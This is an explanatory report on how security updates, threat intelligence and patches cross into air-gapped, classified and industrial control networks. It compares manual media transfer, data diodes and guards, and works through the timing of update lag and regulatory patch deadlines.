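# Moving threat intelligence and security patches into air-gapped and classified networks

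## What isolated networks are and how updates reach them

An isolated network is a group of computers that its owner has cut off from the public internet, either completely or except for a few tightly controlled crossing points. Armed forces and intelligence agencies keep classified information on such networks. Nuclear power stations, factories and utilities use them to run machinery. The separation keeps many attackers out, but it also holds back descriptions of new malware, lists of newly found flaws and the patches that fix them. Someone has to bring these across the boundary, which takes time.

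A *security domain* is a set of systems under one security policy and one level of trust or classification. Where two domains meet, engineers call the more protected one the *high side* and the less protected one the *low side*. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted networks. Data can cross it only if a person moves the data. Synac's glossary entry for *air gap* gives the example of two computers on opposite sides of a room, with someone carrying a disk from one to the other.

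### Keeping secrets in and attacks out

The case for isolation starts with the fact that software defenses such as firewalls and antivirus tools have flaws of their own. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, argue that these tools make attacks harder but can't completely prevent them, because a capable attacker can combine several flaws or attack the defensive software itself. They are mainly concerned with zero-days, flaws that have no patch yet and so leave even fully updated machines vulnerable. Attackers have tended to save zero-days for valuable targets, since wide use prompts the vendor to fix the flaw. Story and den Besten warn that AI is speeding up the discovery of zero-days and may expose more organizations to them.

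Industrial plants have a further reason to isolate their *operational technology*, the computers that control physical processes such as turbines or production lines. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies say in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (January 2026) that these networks often contain products whose makers no longer issue security updates, and that an intrusion can cause physical harm. Because much of this equipment is hard for owners to update or replace, the agencies treat the network boundary as the primary defense against outside threats.

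An intelligence agency fears above all that secrets will leave its network, while a power station's operators worry more about something harmful getting in and interfering with the machinery than about their data.

The classic formal statement of the secrecy goal is the Bell-LaPadula model, which Bell and LaPadula (1973) began to develop in *Secure Computer Systems* at the research organization MITRE. In this model, a user or program may not read information classified above its own level or write information to a lower level. The ban on writing to a lower level stops a program on a Secret network from copying files to an unclassified one, even when the person running the program is allowed to read them. In 1977 Kenneth Biba reversed the model's rules to protect integrity, meaning freedom from tampering. Under his rules, a trusted system may send data to a less trusted one but may not take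 data from it.

A *data diode* is hardware that can physically pass data in only one direction. A common design is a fiber-optic link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. It can enforce either model, depending on which way the owner installs it. An agency protecting secrets installs it so that data can only flow in. Story and den Besten explain that this preserves secrecy even if malware takes over the high side, because the malware cannot send anything out, though it can still damage the systems and data there. If a plant needs to protect machinery, it installs the diode so that data can only flow out, which lets managers outside read temperatures and output figures but prevents anyone outside from sending a command back. The NCSC recommends outbound-only links for industrial systems wherever possible.

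The power station's outward diode also blocks updates, whereas an inward diode on a classified network can carry a patch like any other file. In a February 2022 draft of its reactor cybersecurity guide, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described an acceptable design in which critical equipment sits in the innermost of five levels of protection, and data may flow only outward from there to the next two levels. Updates for that equipment therefore have to go around the diode, mostly on a disc, a drive or a technician's laptop. The NRC's condition was that the plant use several different security measures to ensure that the update contains no known malware and that nobody alters it on the way.

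According to the same draft, a diode alone is not adequate protection, because attackers can also get in through suppliers, portable media, wireless links or physical access. A hand-carried update uses two of those routes. The NRC published the final guide on February 3, 2023, partly in response to concerns that its reactor safety advisers had raised about one-way links (Gavrilas, 2023, *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*).

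### Three ways across

In 2015 the US Army was considering feeding logistics data from unclassified networks into software on classified ones. In *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks*, Arnold (2016) identified three ways it might do so.

*Manual media transfer*, also called sneakernet, means copying files to a disc or drive on one network and loading them by hand on the other. Arnold described it as slow, insecure and prone to human error, but often the standard method. Moving data from a classified network to an unclassified one takes even longer, because a security officer has to review it first, and officers tend to hold back anything doubtful. Updates move in the other direction, so they don't need this secrecy review, but they still need a malware check.

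With a data diode, nobody has to carry a disc. Data travels through it in only one direction, so the receiving computer can't ask for a lost piece again and the software has to compensate. Cost has probably limited its use. Story and den Besten cite commercial products priced above $100,000, although they built the hardware for their own from about $70 worth of ordinary network parts. The NCSC stresses that a diode guarantees only the direction of data, so a malicious file can cross in the permitted direction as easily as a good one.

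A *guard* is a gateway that inspects each item against a policy before letting it cross between security domains. Arnold likened it to a firewall with stronger filtering and far more testing. Some guards work in both directions, and he judged a guard clearly the best choice for the Army's project based on function alone. He also thought a diode would probably be cheaper and easier to maintain if data only had to move from the unclassified side to the classified side, as updates do.

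A *cross-domain solution* is an assured system, often combining diodes and guards, that controls what moves between security domains. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) lists as a common misconception the belief that a risk assessment for one use automatically carries over to another. An agency that already passes formatted messages through a cross-domain solution must therefore assess the risk of sending software patches through it before adding them to the traffic. This delays updates because of the approval process rather than the technology.

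### Classified networks are often connected

Many classified networks are not air-gapped. The US military's Secret-level network, SIPRNet, connects thousands of computers at many sites. Classified networks also exchange data with each other and with less classified ones. Under US Department of Defense (DoD) policy, officials authorize information to flow between security domains when an essential mission requires it, after assessing the risks.

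New Zealand's rules are more detailed. GCSB's *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025), a section of the security manual from the country's signals intelligence agency, requires a cross-domain solution wherever a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret network connects to any other. Highly classified networks may reach the internet only in steps, through a less classified network approved for a direct connection. Where traffic runs both ways, the upward and downward paths must each have a diode and physically separate equipment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an attack on two-way connections in which someone on the low side sends up malicious software, which then leaks data down the return path. Separate paths make this much harder, according to another section of the manual, GCSB's *Diodes*.

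Once a patch has crossed the boundary, administrators can distribute it over the classified network without using more discs, but a worm that gets across can spread the same way.

### What has to cross

*Threat intelligence* is information about attackers and their tools. Much of it consists of machine-readable *indicators*, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses or the hashes (digital fingerprints) of malicious files. A *signature* is a pattern that security tools use to recognize known malicious files or traffic. Vulnerability feeds list known software flaws, and patches repair them. Some security tools now also depend on a trained AI model, and updating that model means shipping new *model weights*, the learned numbers that make it up. The sizes and lifetimes below are rough orders of magnitude, and products vary a lot.

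| What crosses | Typical size | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators | Kilobytes to a few megabytes per batch | Hours to weeks for addresses, longer for file hashes |
| Signatures | Tens to hundreds of megabytes for a full set, far less for one day's changes | Days, since many vendors issue new ones at least daily |
| Vulnerability feeds | Megabytes for recent changes, up to about a gigabyte for a full copy | Days to weeks for the list as a whole, years for a single entry |
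| Patches | Megabytes to several gigabytes | Until a newer patch replaces them, often about a month |
| Model weights | Gigabytes to a terabyte or more | Probably months, depending on how fast the data changes |

At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes up 2 terabytes. The smaller model would fill three ordinary DVDs, while the larger would need more than 400, which rules out carrying it in on burned discs.

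"Useful life" covers several kinds of aging. An address stops being useful when the attacker abandons it. A signature set still works as well on old malware but misses whatever has appeared since. A patch still closes the same hole three years later, but a machine without it becomes steadily easier to attack in the meantime. AI models lose accuracy through *concept drift*, a change after training in the data they process.

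### From release to installation

*Update lag* is the time from an update's public release to its installation on the isolated system. It has six stages. Someone on the low side acquires the update from the vendor, then checks it, typically by scanning it and confirming the vendor's digital signature. The file waits for the next scheduled transfer, then crosses by whichever route the network uses. Staff on the high side test it, ideally on spare equipment, to see whether it breaks anything. Then they install it, which for a patch often means restarting the machine.

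Isolation causes only part of this delay. It adds the extra checking, the wait for a transfer and the crossing, but testing and installation take time on connected networks too. In industry, those last two stages can account for most of the delay. Owl Cyber Defense's *What If You Can't Patch* (2019) explains that large industrial operators plan their downtime far in advance, and that the next opportunity to patch may be months or even more than a year away. Owl sells data diodes and has a commercial interest in customers who can't patch, but its explanation is plausible because stopping production costs money, whether or not a factory has an internet connection. Neglect can also lengthen any of the stages, and isolation isn't the cause when an update is late because no one fetched it.

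### How old the installed signatures are

A little arithmetic shows how the schedule and the processing time combine. Suppose that transfers take place every *P* days and that all the other stages together take *D* days. A signature set is then already *D* days old when staff install it. It stays in use for *P* days, until the next set arrives, and by then its age has reached *D* + *P*. Since the age rises steadily between these two values, its average lies halfway:

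average age = (*D* + (*D* + *P*)) / 2 = *D* + *P*/2

If transfers are weekly and processing takes two days, the set is two days old on the day it is installed and nine days old just before the next set replaces it. Its average age is 2 + 3.5 = 5.5 days.

The formula also gives the average lag of a signature released at a random moment, which is half the transfer interval plus the processing time. These calculations assume that the vendor publishes continuously, that processing time is constant and that no transfer fails. If staff miss one weekly transfer, the installed set grows to 16 days old instead of nine.

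More frequent transfers help only up to a point. Going from weekly to daily in this example cuts the average age of the signatures from 5.5 days to 2.5. One guard that Arnold examined could handle compressed files about every five minutes, which would make the wait negligible, but the signatures would still be two days old if checking and testing took two days. If an update has to cross two boundaries in turn, each with weekly transfers and a two-day delay, and nobody coordinates the schedules, the average age rises to 11 days.

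Patches that need a shutdown also have to wait for one after they arrive. If a plant stops for maintenance once a year, a patch that arrives at a random time waits another six months on average, compared with three and a half days for the weekly transfer. Replacing the disc with a diode or a guard would therefore hardly shorten the total wait.

### The exposure window

An update lag matters more when attackers can exploit the flaw before the patch is installed. The *exposure window* is the part of the lag during which a working attack on the flaw exists. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on March 1, a working attack appears on March 15 and the isolated site installs the patch on April 10. The update lag is 40 days and the exposure window is 26. For a zero-day that attackers were using before the patch came out, the window covers the whole lag. The window measures only time, and an attacker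 still has to get the attack across the boundary.

Small changes in attackers' speed can greatly change the exposure window. In the weekly example, the lag for a patch that needs no shutdown is spread evenly between two and nine days. If a working attack appears seven days after each patch, only the patches that just missed a transfer leave any exposure, and the average over all patches is about 0.3 days. If the attack appears after one day, every patch leaves some exposure, and the average rises to 4.5 days, roughly 16 times as long, even though the site handles its updates the same way.

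## Antivirus updates carried by hand into industrial plants

The computers that run a plant's machinery often can't download new antivirus signatures from the vendor or a company server, as office computers usually do. CISA's *Recommended Practice* (2018), a short guide from the US government's civilian cyber defense agency, places the plant's update server in a *demilitarized zone*, a buffer network between the office and the control system. Each network may exchange traffic only with its immediate neighbors, so the update server can't reach the vendor or the company's antivirus server.

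CISA describes one solution, a twelve-step manual media transfer. It concedes that this takes more labor than automatic updating but calls it "not prohibitively time-consuming", though it gives no times for any of the steps.

### The twelve steps

The hours below are illustrative figures for a plant with about 40 Windows computers, a central update server and a spare system for testing. They include only staff time, for one set of antivirus signatures and for one month's batch of patches.

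| Step | What it guards against | Signatures (hours) | Patches (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the source | A fake update site | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2. Download to a dedicated computer | Malware on a machine that staff also use for email and browsing | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3. Scan the files | Known malware in the download | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4. Check each file's hash | Tampering or damage on the way | 0.1 | 0.5 |
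| 5. Scan or wipe the drive, or take a new disc | Malware left over from earlier use | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6. Copy the files to media kept only for updates | Infection through other uses of the drive | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 7. Lock the media against writing | Later changes to the files | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8. Try the update on the test system | An update that breaks the control software | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| 9. Scan the media again | Infection from the test system | 0.2 | 0.5 |
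| 10. Install on one non-critical machine | A fault that the test system didn't reveal | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 11. Install on the rest | Machines left unprotected | 0.5 | 12.0 |
| 12. Monitor the plant | Faults that appear slowly | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| **Total** | | **3.5** | **30.0** |

Step 4, the hash check, can catch tampering that the scan in step 3 misses. A scanner recognizes only malware that resembles something it already knows, so it would probably miss a file that an attacker had built for this particular plant. Staff compute a hash of the downloaded file and compare it with the one the vendor publishes. If the file has been changed, the two will differ. Automatic updates often have only a cyclic redundancy check, a short checksum that catches transmission errors. An attacker can alter a file without changing its checksum, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a modern cryptographic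 hash. Someone who controls the vendor's website could replace both the file and the published hash, but CISA considers that harder to do and easier for the vendor to notice.

The testing steps exist because antivirus software can disrupt a plant. Scanning uses processor time and memory, which old workstations may not have to spare, and CISA knows of control applications that malfunctioned after someone installed or updated an antivirus product. It advises updating the office network first, then the demilitarized zone and finally the control network. Within each, the least critical machines go first, so the backup operator screen gets the update before the primary one. Some companies skip the test system and test on the office network instead. CISA advises against this because office computers differ too much from the ones that run machinery.

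### Daily signatures and monthly patches

At 3.5 hours a set, updating signatures every day takes about 1,280 hours a year, roughly 70% of a full-time job. Weekly signature updates take 182 hours a year and monthly patches take 360. On these figures, CISA's claim holds for weekly signatures and monthly patches. For daily signatures, it depends on the size of the company, because a large refinery could pay for most of an extra employee but a small water utility probably couldn't.

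Testing affects the total time most. If the plant automated much of it, cutting steps 8, 10 and 12 from a combined two hours to half an hour, daily updating would take 730 hours a year.

Carrying updates in on a disc or drive adds very little of the work. Only steps 5, 6, 7 and 9 exist because of it, and they take 0.6 of the 3.5 hours for signatures and one of the 30 hours for patches. A connected plant that followed the rest of CISA's advice would spend nearly as long. It could save much more time by letting updates flow automatically from server to server, which CISA calls "daisy chaining", but CISA warns that busy staff are then tempted to skip the plant's procedures for approving changes.

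Switching from weekly to daily updates would take the plant about 1,100 extra hours a year and make its signatures only three days fresher on average. If staff finish each set in half a day, the installed signatures are on average one day old with daily transfers (0.5 + 0.5) and four days old with weekly ones (0.5 + 3.5).

Peterson, in *Unidirectional Security in SCADA*, an undated blog post about industrial control networks, favors weekly signature updates, with extra transfers in an emergency. Many plants were updating daily or almost daily when he wrote, but he doubted that people would reliably carry out a manual task that often. He also pointed out that every use of a USB drive is another chance to bring in an infection. If, for illustration, one transfer in 10,000 infected the plant, the chance of at least one infection in a year would be about 3.6% with daily transfers and 0.5% with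 weekly ones.

Peterson's other reason is that antivirus software mainly stops common malware that arrives by accident. Someone attacking a particular plant can easily modify their malware until the scanner misses it, however new the signatures are. This seems right for targeted attacks, but it's less convincing for a new worm in its first few days, when the worm is already common and week-old signatures don't include it.

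A plant on a weekly schedule can make up some of the difference by scanning files as they enter. The dedicated download computer has an internet connection and can refresh its own signatures every hour, so any file that staff bring in through it is scanned with current signatures, even if the machines inside are a week behind.

### Plants behind an outward-facing diode

Peterson was writing for owners who had replaced the firewall around their control network with a diode that only let data out. With a firewall, a server on the control network requests updates from the demilitarized zone, which gets them from the internet through the office network. With the diode, the server can still send a request, but the update can't get in.

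An owner with one outward diode can therefore either carry the update in by hand or temporarily reverse the link. Some one-way gateways can do this on a schedule. For example, the gateway might stop sending readings out at 2 a.m. on Sundays and accept files for half an hour, during which managers outside can't monitor the plant. Because data never flows both ways at once, an outside attacker can't send a command to a machine in the plant and watch the response. But malware that enters during the half hour can still act on its own and send data out once the link switches back.

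Peterson considered adding a second diode that points inward. This suits daily signature updates because nobody has to carry them in. But the inbound path stays open all year, and an attacker who formatted the data correctly could send in a false signature that stops the control system. For a plant that patches only four times a year, he thought a USB drive was better, partly because a second gateway costs too much for so little use. If he had to choose one method for everything, he would choose the USB drive.

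### What the electricity rule allows

*CIP-007-6*, a mandatory standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), limits how freely electricity companies in North America can set their patching schedules. NERC writes the reliability rules for the high-voltage grid, and this standard applies to control systems that NERC's criteria rate as having a medium or high impact on the grid. Standalone systems must comply too, because malware can reach them without a network, either by accident or on purpose. Regulators approved revised standards in 2026, but the revisions take effect only in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

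A company must assess at least once every 35 calendar days which newly released security patches apply to its equipment. Within 35 days of completing an assessment, it must either install each applicable patch or have a dated plan for reducing the risk from the flaw. A company that always installs its patches can therefore take up to 70 days, because a patch released just after one assessment may wait 35 days for the next and another 35 for installation. If patches come out at random times, a company that uses the full allowance takes 52.5 days on average.

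The real limit is much looser, for two reasons. Control-system vendors often have to approve a patch from, say, Microsoft before a plant can safely use it, and a company may name the control-system vendor as the source it monitors. The first 35 days then start at the vendor's approval. The company can also choose the plan over the patch. If approval takes *V* days and the plan allows *M* days, the longest compliant delay is

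*V* + 35 + 35 + *M*

and the standard caps neither *V* nor *M*. Suppose Microsoft releases a patch on January 1 and the control-system vendor approves it on March 2, just after the company has finished an assessment. The next assessment is due on April 6, and the company has until May 11 to install the patch or write a plan. By then 130 days have passed. If the plan is to wait for a shutdown a year later, the total comes to 495 days.

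NERC's guidance states that there is "no maximum timeframe", because changing a running system carries its own risks and may have to wait for a planned outage. A plan can name an event, such as the next outage of at least two days, instead of a date. A senior manager can approve an extension. The plan can omit the patch if the company has dealt with the flaw another way, such as by disabling the service that contains it.

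Auditors expect more than a promise to install the patch later. A company told Alrich (2017), who blogs about the grid's security rules, that its auditor had said explaining the delay and naming an installation date was not enough. An auditor Alrich then consulted said the plan should show when and how the company will address the vulnerability.

The standard sets no deadline for updating antivirus signatures and only requires companies to have a process for testing and installing them. NERC suggests treating machines differently according to how they are used. An operator workstation where people plug in portable drives might get the latest signatures with minimal testing, while a machine the plant can't do without should get them only after thorough tests, because a false alarm could disable it.

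A weekly disc fits easily within these limits, since waiting for it uses up at most seven of the 70 days.

### Measured delays

*Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017), the best-known measurement of industrial patching, tracked how many of more than 100,000 internet-visible industrial devices moved to a patched version after a flaw was disclosed. The conference abstract gives the share patched within 60 days as under 30%, but the full article gives 50%, so at least half of the devices were still running vulnerable software at that point.

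An internet scan can't detect a device behind an air gap or an outward diode, so the study didn't measure isolated plants. Owners who leave a controller open to the internet may be less careful than most, in which case isolated plants might patch faster. But the exposed controllers were also easier to update than isolated ones. The study shows that long delays occur even when updates don't have to cross an air gap or diode.

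More recent evidence comes from surveys, several by TXOne Networks, which sells security products for industrial machines that owners can't easily patch. SecurityWeek's *Organizations Still Not Patching OT Due to Disruption Concerns* reports on the company's 2024 survey of 150 executives. Some 85% said their organizations didn't patch regularly, and a majority patched quarterly or less often. The most common obstacles were a lack of staff or expertise (48%), concern about downtime (47%) and a lack of vendor support or patch testing (43%).

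In TXOne Networks' *Annual OT/ICS Cybersecurity Report* (2026), 90% of the 200 executives surveyed said they applied security updates frequently, which looks like a complete reversal of the company's earlier figures. Industry is unlikely to have changed this much in so short a time. The two surveys had different respondents and apparently asked different questions, and executives could interpret "frequently" as they liked. A more useful figure from the 2026 survey is that only 24% of organizations got updates to more than 90% of their equipment. A company can patch its newer Windows machines every month and never update the old controllers next to them. TXOne Networks' *From Visibility to Action*, a fuller account of these results, lists compatibility with systems that are no longer supported as the leading obstacle (51%).

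TXOne benefits when customers believe that patching is impractical, which is a reason to distrust the exact percentages. However, NERC's guidance and CISA's procedure describe the same obstacles.

### Waiting for the vendor, the shutdown or the disc

In the 2024 survey, 41% of organizations delayed patches until the vendor supported them. Installing a patch without the vendor's approval risks losing the vendor's support, which many organizations need to keep operating. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey by SANS, a security training company, which found that 58% of respondents would be out of operation within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared.

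In the past, plants also had good reason to wait for the vendor before installing patches. *Window of exposure… a real problem for SCADA systems?* (2013), from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, cites US government figures from 2011 in which 60% of patches for control-system products failed to fix the intended flaw. Around the same time, more than half of 364 publicly known flaws had no patch to carry into a plant.

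Plants wait for a shutdown because a conventional patch takes effect when the device restarts and loads the new code, and restarting a controller in the middle of a process isn't practical (Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos, 2023). Their paper, *ICSPatch*, presents a tool that patches controllers while they run. Most plants use planned downtime instead, and nearly 60% of the executives in the 2024 survey said they did.

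Operators can rarely run a plant by hand for a few days while its computers are down. Of the 696 practitioners in the SANS survey, only 15% said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. SANS asked about cyberattacks, but a long round of patching would raise the same difficulty.

The network boundary was not among the three leading obstacles in the 2024 survey. A small part of the burden it creates may be hidden in the staff shortage, since carrying files across it takes people's time. But few of these companies are likely to have much of a boundary. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an analysis by the security vendor Forescout, which found that industrial devices often share a network segment with a company's other equipment.

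In an invented but plausible case, the vendor takes 60 days to approve a patch, a disc goes in every week and the plant shuts down twice a year. After approval, the patch waits an average of 3.5 days for the disc and about 91 days for the shutdown, so the disc causes roughly 2% of the total delay.

By contrast, most of the delay for antivirus signatures comes from waiting for the disc that carries them. Signatures rarely need a shutdown, and under CISA's procedure they don't wait for a control-system vendor. If the disc is weekly and handling takes half a day, the wait for the disc accounts for 3.5 of the four days. A faster route across the boundary would therefore get signatures into the plant much sooner.

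### Filtering traffic instead of patching

A machine that can't take a patch may still be safe if the attack never reaches it. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) recommends placing a firewall with an intrusion prevention system directly in front of such a machine. The system drops incoming traffic that matches signatures of known attacks. Engineers call this *virtual patching* because it blocks attacks on a flaw without changing the flawed software. Lee works for Cisco, which sells firewalls, but still ranks the approved patch as the best option. CISA's 2018 guide also mentions firewalls that can stop malware crossing a network.

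He also recommends *segmentation*, which means dividing a network so that each machine can communicate only with the few others it needs. This works particularly well in plants, where a controller may exchange data with the same handful of computers for years.

Plants need a substitute for patching, but vendors seldom offer one. Huff, Gandu and Novák (2025), in *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!*, examined all 1,391 flaws in CISA's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. They estimated that 65% could plausibly occur in industrial environments, mostly in ordinary software such as Windows and web browsers. Attackers can exploit nearly three-quarters of those without any action by a user. Only 13% of the flaws in the catalog came with specific advice on what to do other than patch. With funding from the US Department of Energy, the team then devised 252 countermeasures for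 198 of the flaws. Segmentation was the most common, and the researchers expected it to be highly effective in more than half of the cases where it applied. They based that judgment on descriptions of the attacks and didn't test the countermeasures in a plant.

Attackers' growing speed strengthens the case for such measures. In *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), the industrial security consultancy Ampyx Cyber discusses a CISA alert of November 30, 2026 about tools that use AI agents to carry out attacks. CISA says the tools make attacks faster and more numerous but don't change the tactics or the flaws they exploit. Ampyx Cyber concludes that plants can't patch within three days and should concentrate on keeping control systems off the internet. An isolated plant has already done this, but Lee warns that staff and contractors often create shortcuts around air gaps and even diodes.

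A filter can shorten the wait considerably because its new signatures don't require the machine behind it to restart. With a weekly disc, they arrive after about four days on average, while the patch can't be installed until a shutdown.

But the filter needs those signatures, and Lee assumes the intrusion prevention system is up to date. If the filter sits inside an isolated network, its signatures have to cross the boundary just as antivirus signatures do. A filter outside the boundary can update itself from the internet, but it inspects only the traffic that passes through it. It can't stop malware that a technician brings in on a laptop, and at a plant with a true air gap it has no traffic to inspect.

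Segmentation with a list of permitted connections needs no signatures, so it works as well against new attacks as against known ones. It fails when the attack comes from a computer on the list, such as an engineer's workstation infected by a USB drive. The plant then depends on the filter between that workstation and the controller. Staff must test the filter's new signatures before installing them, because a signature that wrongly matches a legitimate command could stop the machinery.

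## Patches sent through one-way links

A diode that points inward can bring patches into a closed network without anyone carrying a disc. CELAR, a French defense ministry laboratory, was already moving Windows updates this way in 2006. *Diode réseau et ExeFilter* (Lagadec, 2006) describes the system, which CELAR built partly because it knew of no such product on sale in France. Lagadec classed it as a prototype in "semi-production", but it had carried updates successfully for several months. He explains it in far more detail than the companies selling newer systems explain theirs.

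### One patch, from Microsoft to the closed network

A new Windows patch first reaches a *staging server*, a machine on the low side that collects updates before they cross. CELAR's staging server ran Windows Server Update Services (WSUS), a Microsoft program that downloads each update once and distributes it to an organization's computers. Every WSUS server used to need an internet connection, but in mid-2005 a new version let administrators copy one server's database to another as ordinary files, so CELAR could run one server on each side of its diode.

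Microsoft's *Set Up a Disconnected Network (Import and Export the Updates)* describes the copying in three steps. Administrators first make sure that the two servers have compatible settings, including the languages they collect updates for. They then copy the patch files and finally export the *metadata*, the database records that describe each patch. The internal server needs both the files and the metadata, because it can't offer a patch without a record of it or install one without its file. Another version of the instructions, Microsoft's *Set Up a Disconnected Network (Import and Export Updates)*, suggests copying only files that have changed since the last transfer.

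Before the patch crosses, someone on the low side should scan it, compare its hash with the published one and verify Microsoft's digital signature. CELAR had also written a strict filter for incoming files, ExeFilter, but it blocked anything executable, which includes patches. The signature therefore has to be the main safeguard for patches.

The high side should verify the signature again, because an attacker could take over the staging server after the first check. In October 2025, WSUS had a flaw that could let an attacker control the server and send malicious updates, which a diode wouldn't stop, to the computers that rely on it, according to *A Vulnerability in Microsoft Windows Server Update Services (WSUS) Could Allow for Remote Code Execution* (2025), an advisory from MS-ISAC, a US center that shares warnings among state and local governments. CISA's *Microsoft Releases Out-of-Band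 Security Update to Mitigate Windows Server Update Service Vulnerability* (2025) urged organizations to install an emergency patch dated October 23, because an earlier one hadn't fully fixed the flaw.

A *sending proxy*, a program on the low side, next picks up the approved files and sends them through the diode. CELAR's program, BlindFTP, cut each file into blocks and labeled every block with the file's name, size and date, the block's position and a checksum for the whole file. The *receiving proxy* on the high side could use any block that arrived, even if it had missed all the earlier ones. It assembled the patch in a temporary file, verified the checksum and moved the finished file into place. It also checked the file's name, because an attacker could otherwise craft one that made the program write to another folder.

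An administrator then imports the metadata into the internal WSUS server, and the computers on the closed network get the patch from there as usual. The import can be slow. RP (2023), an administrator new to WSUS, reported on Microsoft's support forum that one had been running for about 20 hours without finishing. That is a single anecdote, and something may have gone wrong, but a diode wouldn't have helped because the import happens after the transfer.

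### Newer deployments

Commercial systems have much the same layout. Nexor, which sells diodes, describes a UK government agency that needed patches on a classified network with no outside connection. The agency's patches go from a staging area through an upstream proxy, a diode and a downstream proxy. Nexor says the system made updates more timely and lowered maintenance costs, but gives no figures.

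Another vendor account, Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl Computing Technologies Deploys Secure Software Update Solution at US National Laboratory* (2017), describes an unnamed laboratory that had been carrying software updates on portable media. Owl's system compares each file with a manifest, checks its type and checksum, scans it for viruses, and quarantines any file that fails. Owl says this is faster and more secure than portable media but, again, gives no measurements. Owl's diode technology came from another laboratory, Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure* describes how Curt Nilsen, who worked on arms-control monitoring, put a light-emitting diode at one end of a link and a photodetector at the other.

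The best source for transfer times is a user guide from Livermore Computing, the supercomputing center of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The laboratory's one-way link carries users' files of all kinds from its unclassified networks to its classified ones. Files join the queue within five minutes and typically arrive within 10 to 15 minutes. Alternatively, operators can write the files to tape and carry it across, which generally takes up to four hours.

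Tape's one advantage is that its users get an email when their files arrive. Users of the one-way link get no notice and have to log in on the classified side to check. The system deletes uncollected files after several days. The link also replaces hyphens and some other characters in file names with underscores, so an update server that looks for packages by their exact names could fail to find them. Livermore Computing advises users to pack files with such names into a single archive before sending them.

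### Sending without acknowledgments

Most downloads use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), in which the two computers exchange messages to open a connection and the receiver then acknowledges data as it arrives. If an acknowledgment is missing, the sender resends that data. A diode blocks the reply to the sender's opening message, so the sender never starts sending the file.

Diode software uses the User Datagram Protocol (UDP) instead, which sends packets without waiting for replies. Programs that expect TCP can still work if there is a proxy at each end. On the low side, the proxy completes a normal TCP exchange with the staging server and then passes the data on by UDP. A computer normally finds another machine's hardware address by broadcasting a request, but a one-way link blocks the reply, so CELAR's engineers had to enter the receiver's address by hand.

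UDP doesn't replace lost packets. Suppose a 1 GB patch travels in packets of 1,400 bytes, the size Lagadec gives as an example, and one packet in 10,000 goes missing at random. Ignoring the space that labels take up, the file needs

1,000,000,000 / 1,400 ≈ 714,286 packets

and one pass loses about 71 of them. A single missing packet is enough to make the signature check fail, so the patch is useless. If the sender transmits every packet twice, a piece is missing only when both copies are lost, which has a probability of 1 in 100 million. The expected number of missing pieces is then

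714,286 × (1/10,000)² ≈ 0.007

so about one patch in 140 arrives incomplete. A third copy reduces this to fewer than one in a million.

CELAR typically sent each file 10 or 20 times, more than this arithmetic suggests was necessary, but its losses were not random. They occurred when the receiving computer was too busy, often because it was writing to its hard disk, and its memory for incoming packets filled up. During a bad spell, it could lose far more than one packet in 10,000. Even if one packet in ten went missing, ten passes would leave an expected 0.00007 missing pieces out of 714,286.

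Repeating whole files also helps when the receiver is switched off. Arnold lists receiver downtime as a major weakness of diodes, since anything sent during it is lost, and the receiving computer has to restart now and then to install its own patches. At CELAR's average speed of 12 megabits per second, one pass of a 1 GB file takes about 11 minutes and ten passes take just under two hours, so a short restart would spoil one or two of the ten. Arnold also mentions sending through several diodes at once or to several receivers, but notes that no such method can guarantee delivery.

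*Error-correcting codes* protect against packet loss with less extra data than sending everything twice. In the simplest kind, the sender transmits packets A and B and then a third packet that combines them. If either A or B is lost, the receiver can work it out from the other two packets. Better codes protect larger groups. With an ideal code, the sender can add two repair packets to every 100 data packets, and the receiver can recover the data if any two of the 102 are lost. The 1 GB example would have 7,143 such groups, and the patch would fail if any group lost three or more packets. This would happen in about one in 800 transfers, compared with one in 140 when the sender transmits everything twice, and the extra data would be 2% instead of 100%.

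This works only if losses are scattered. The code could not recover three lost packets in a row if they all belonged to one group. The usual remedy is *interleaving*, sending packets from several groups in turn so that a burst of losses takes only a few from each. The two copies of a repeated packet also need to be spaced apart, because the same burst can easily remove both if they are sent back to back.

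### A diode made from ordinary network parts

Many optical converters won't transmit unless they are also receiving light, which complicates building a diode from standard equipment. CELAR attached a third converter just to supply a signal, which worked with most models. Lagadec thought it would be more elegant to loop some of the sender's own light back to it, but that would have required non-standard hardware.

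Twenty years later, Story and den Besten described a diode that does this with ordinary parts. They joined two gigabit network converters with a fiber-optic splitter, which divides the sender's light between two fibers. One leads to the receiver and the other returns to the sender's input. No fiber leads back from the receiver, and they covered its unused transmitter with electrical tape.

They then tested four programs on Linux by repeatedly sending 125 megabytes of random data. Netcat is a general-purpose networking tool, while UDPcast and lidi use error-correcting codes. The fourth, pydiode, which they wrote themselves, relies on repetition. The table shows some of their results, each from 10,000 transfers.

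| Program | Protection | Successful transfers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| UDPcast | None | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast | 25% repair data, speed limit of 750 Mbit/s | 100% | 3.98 s |
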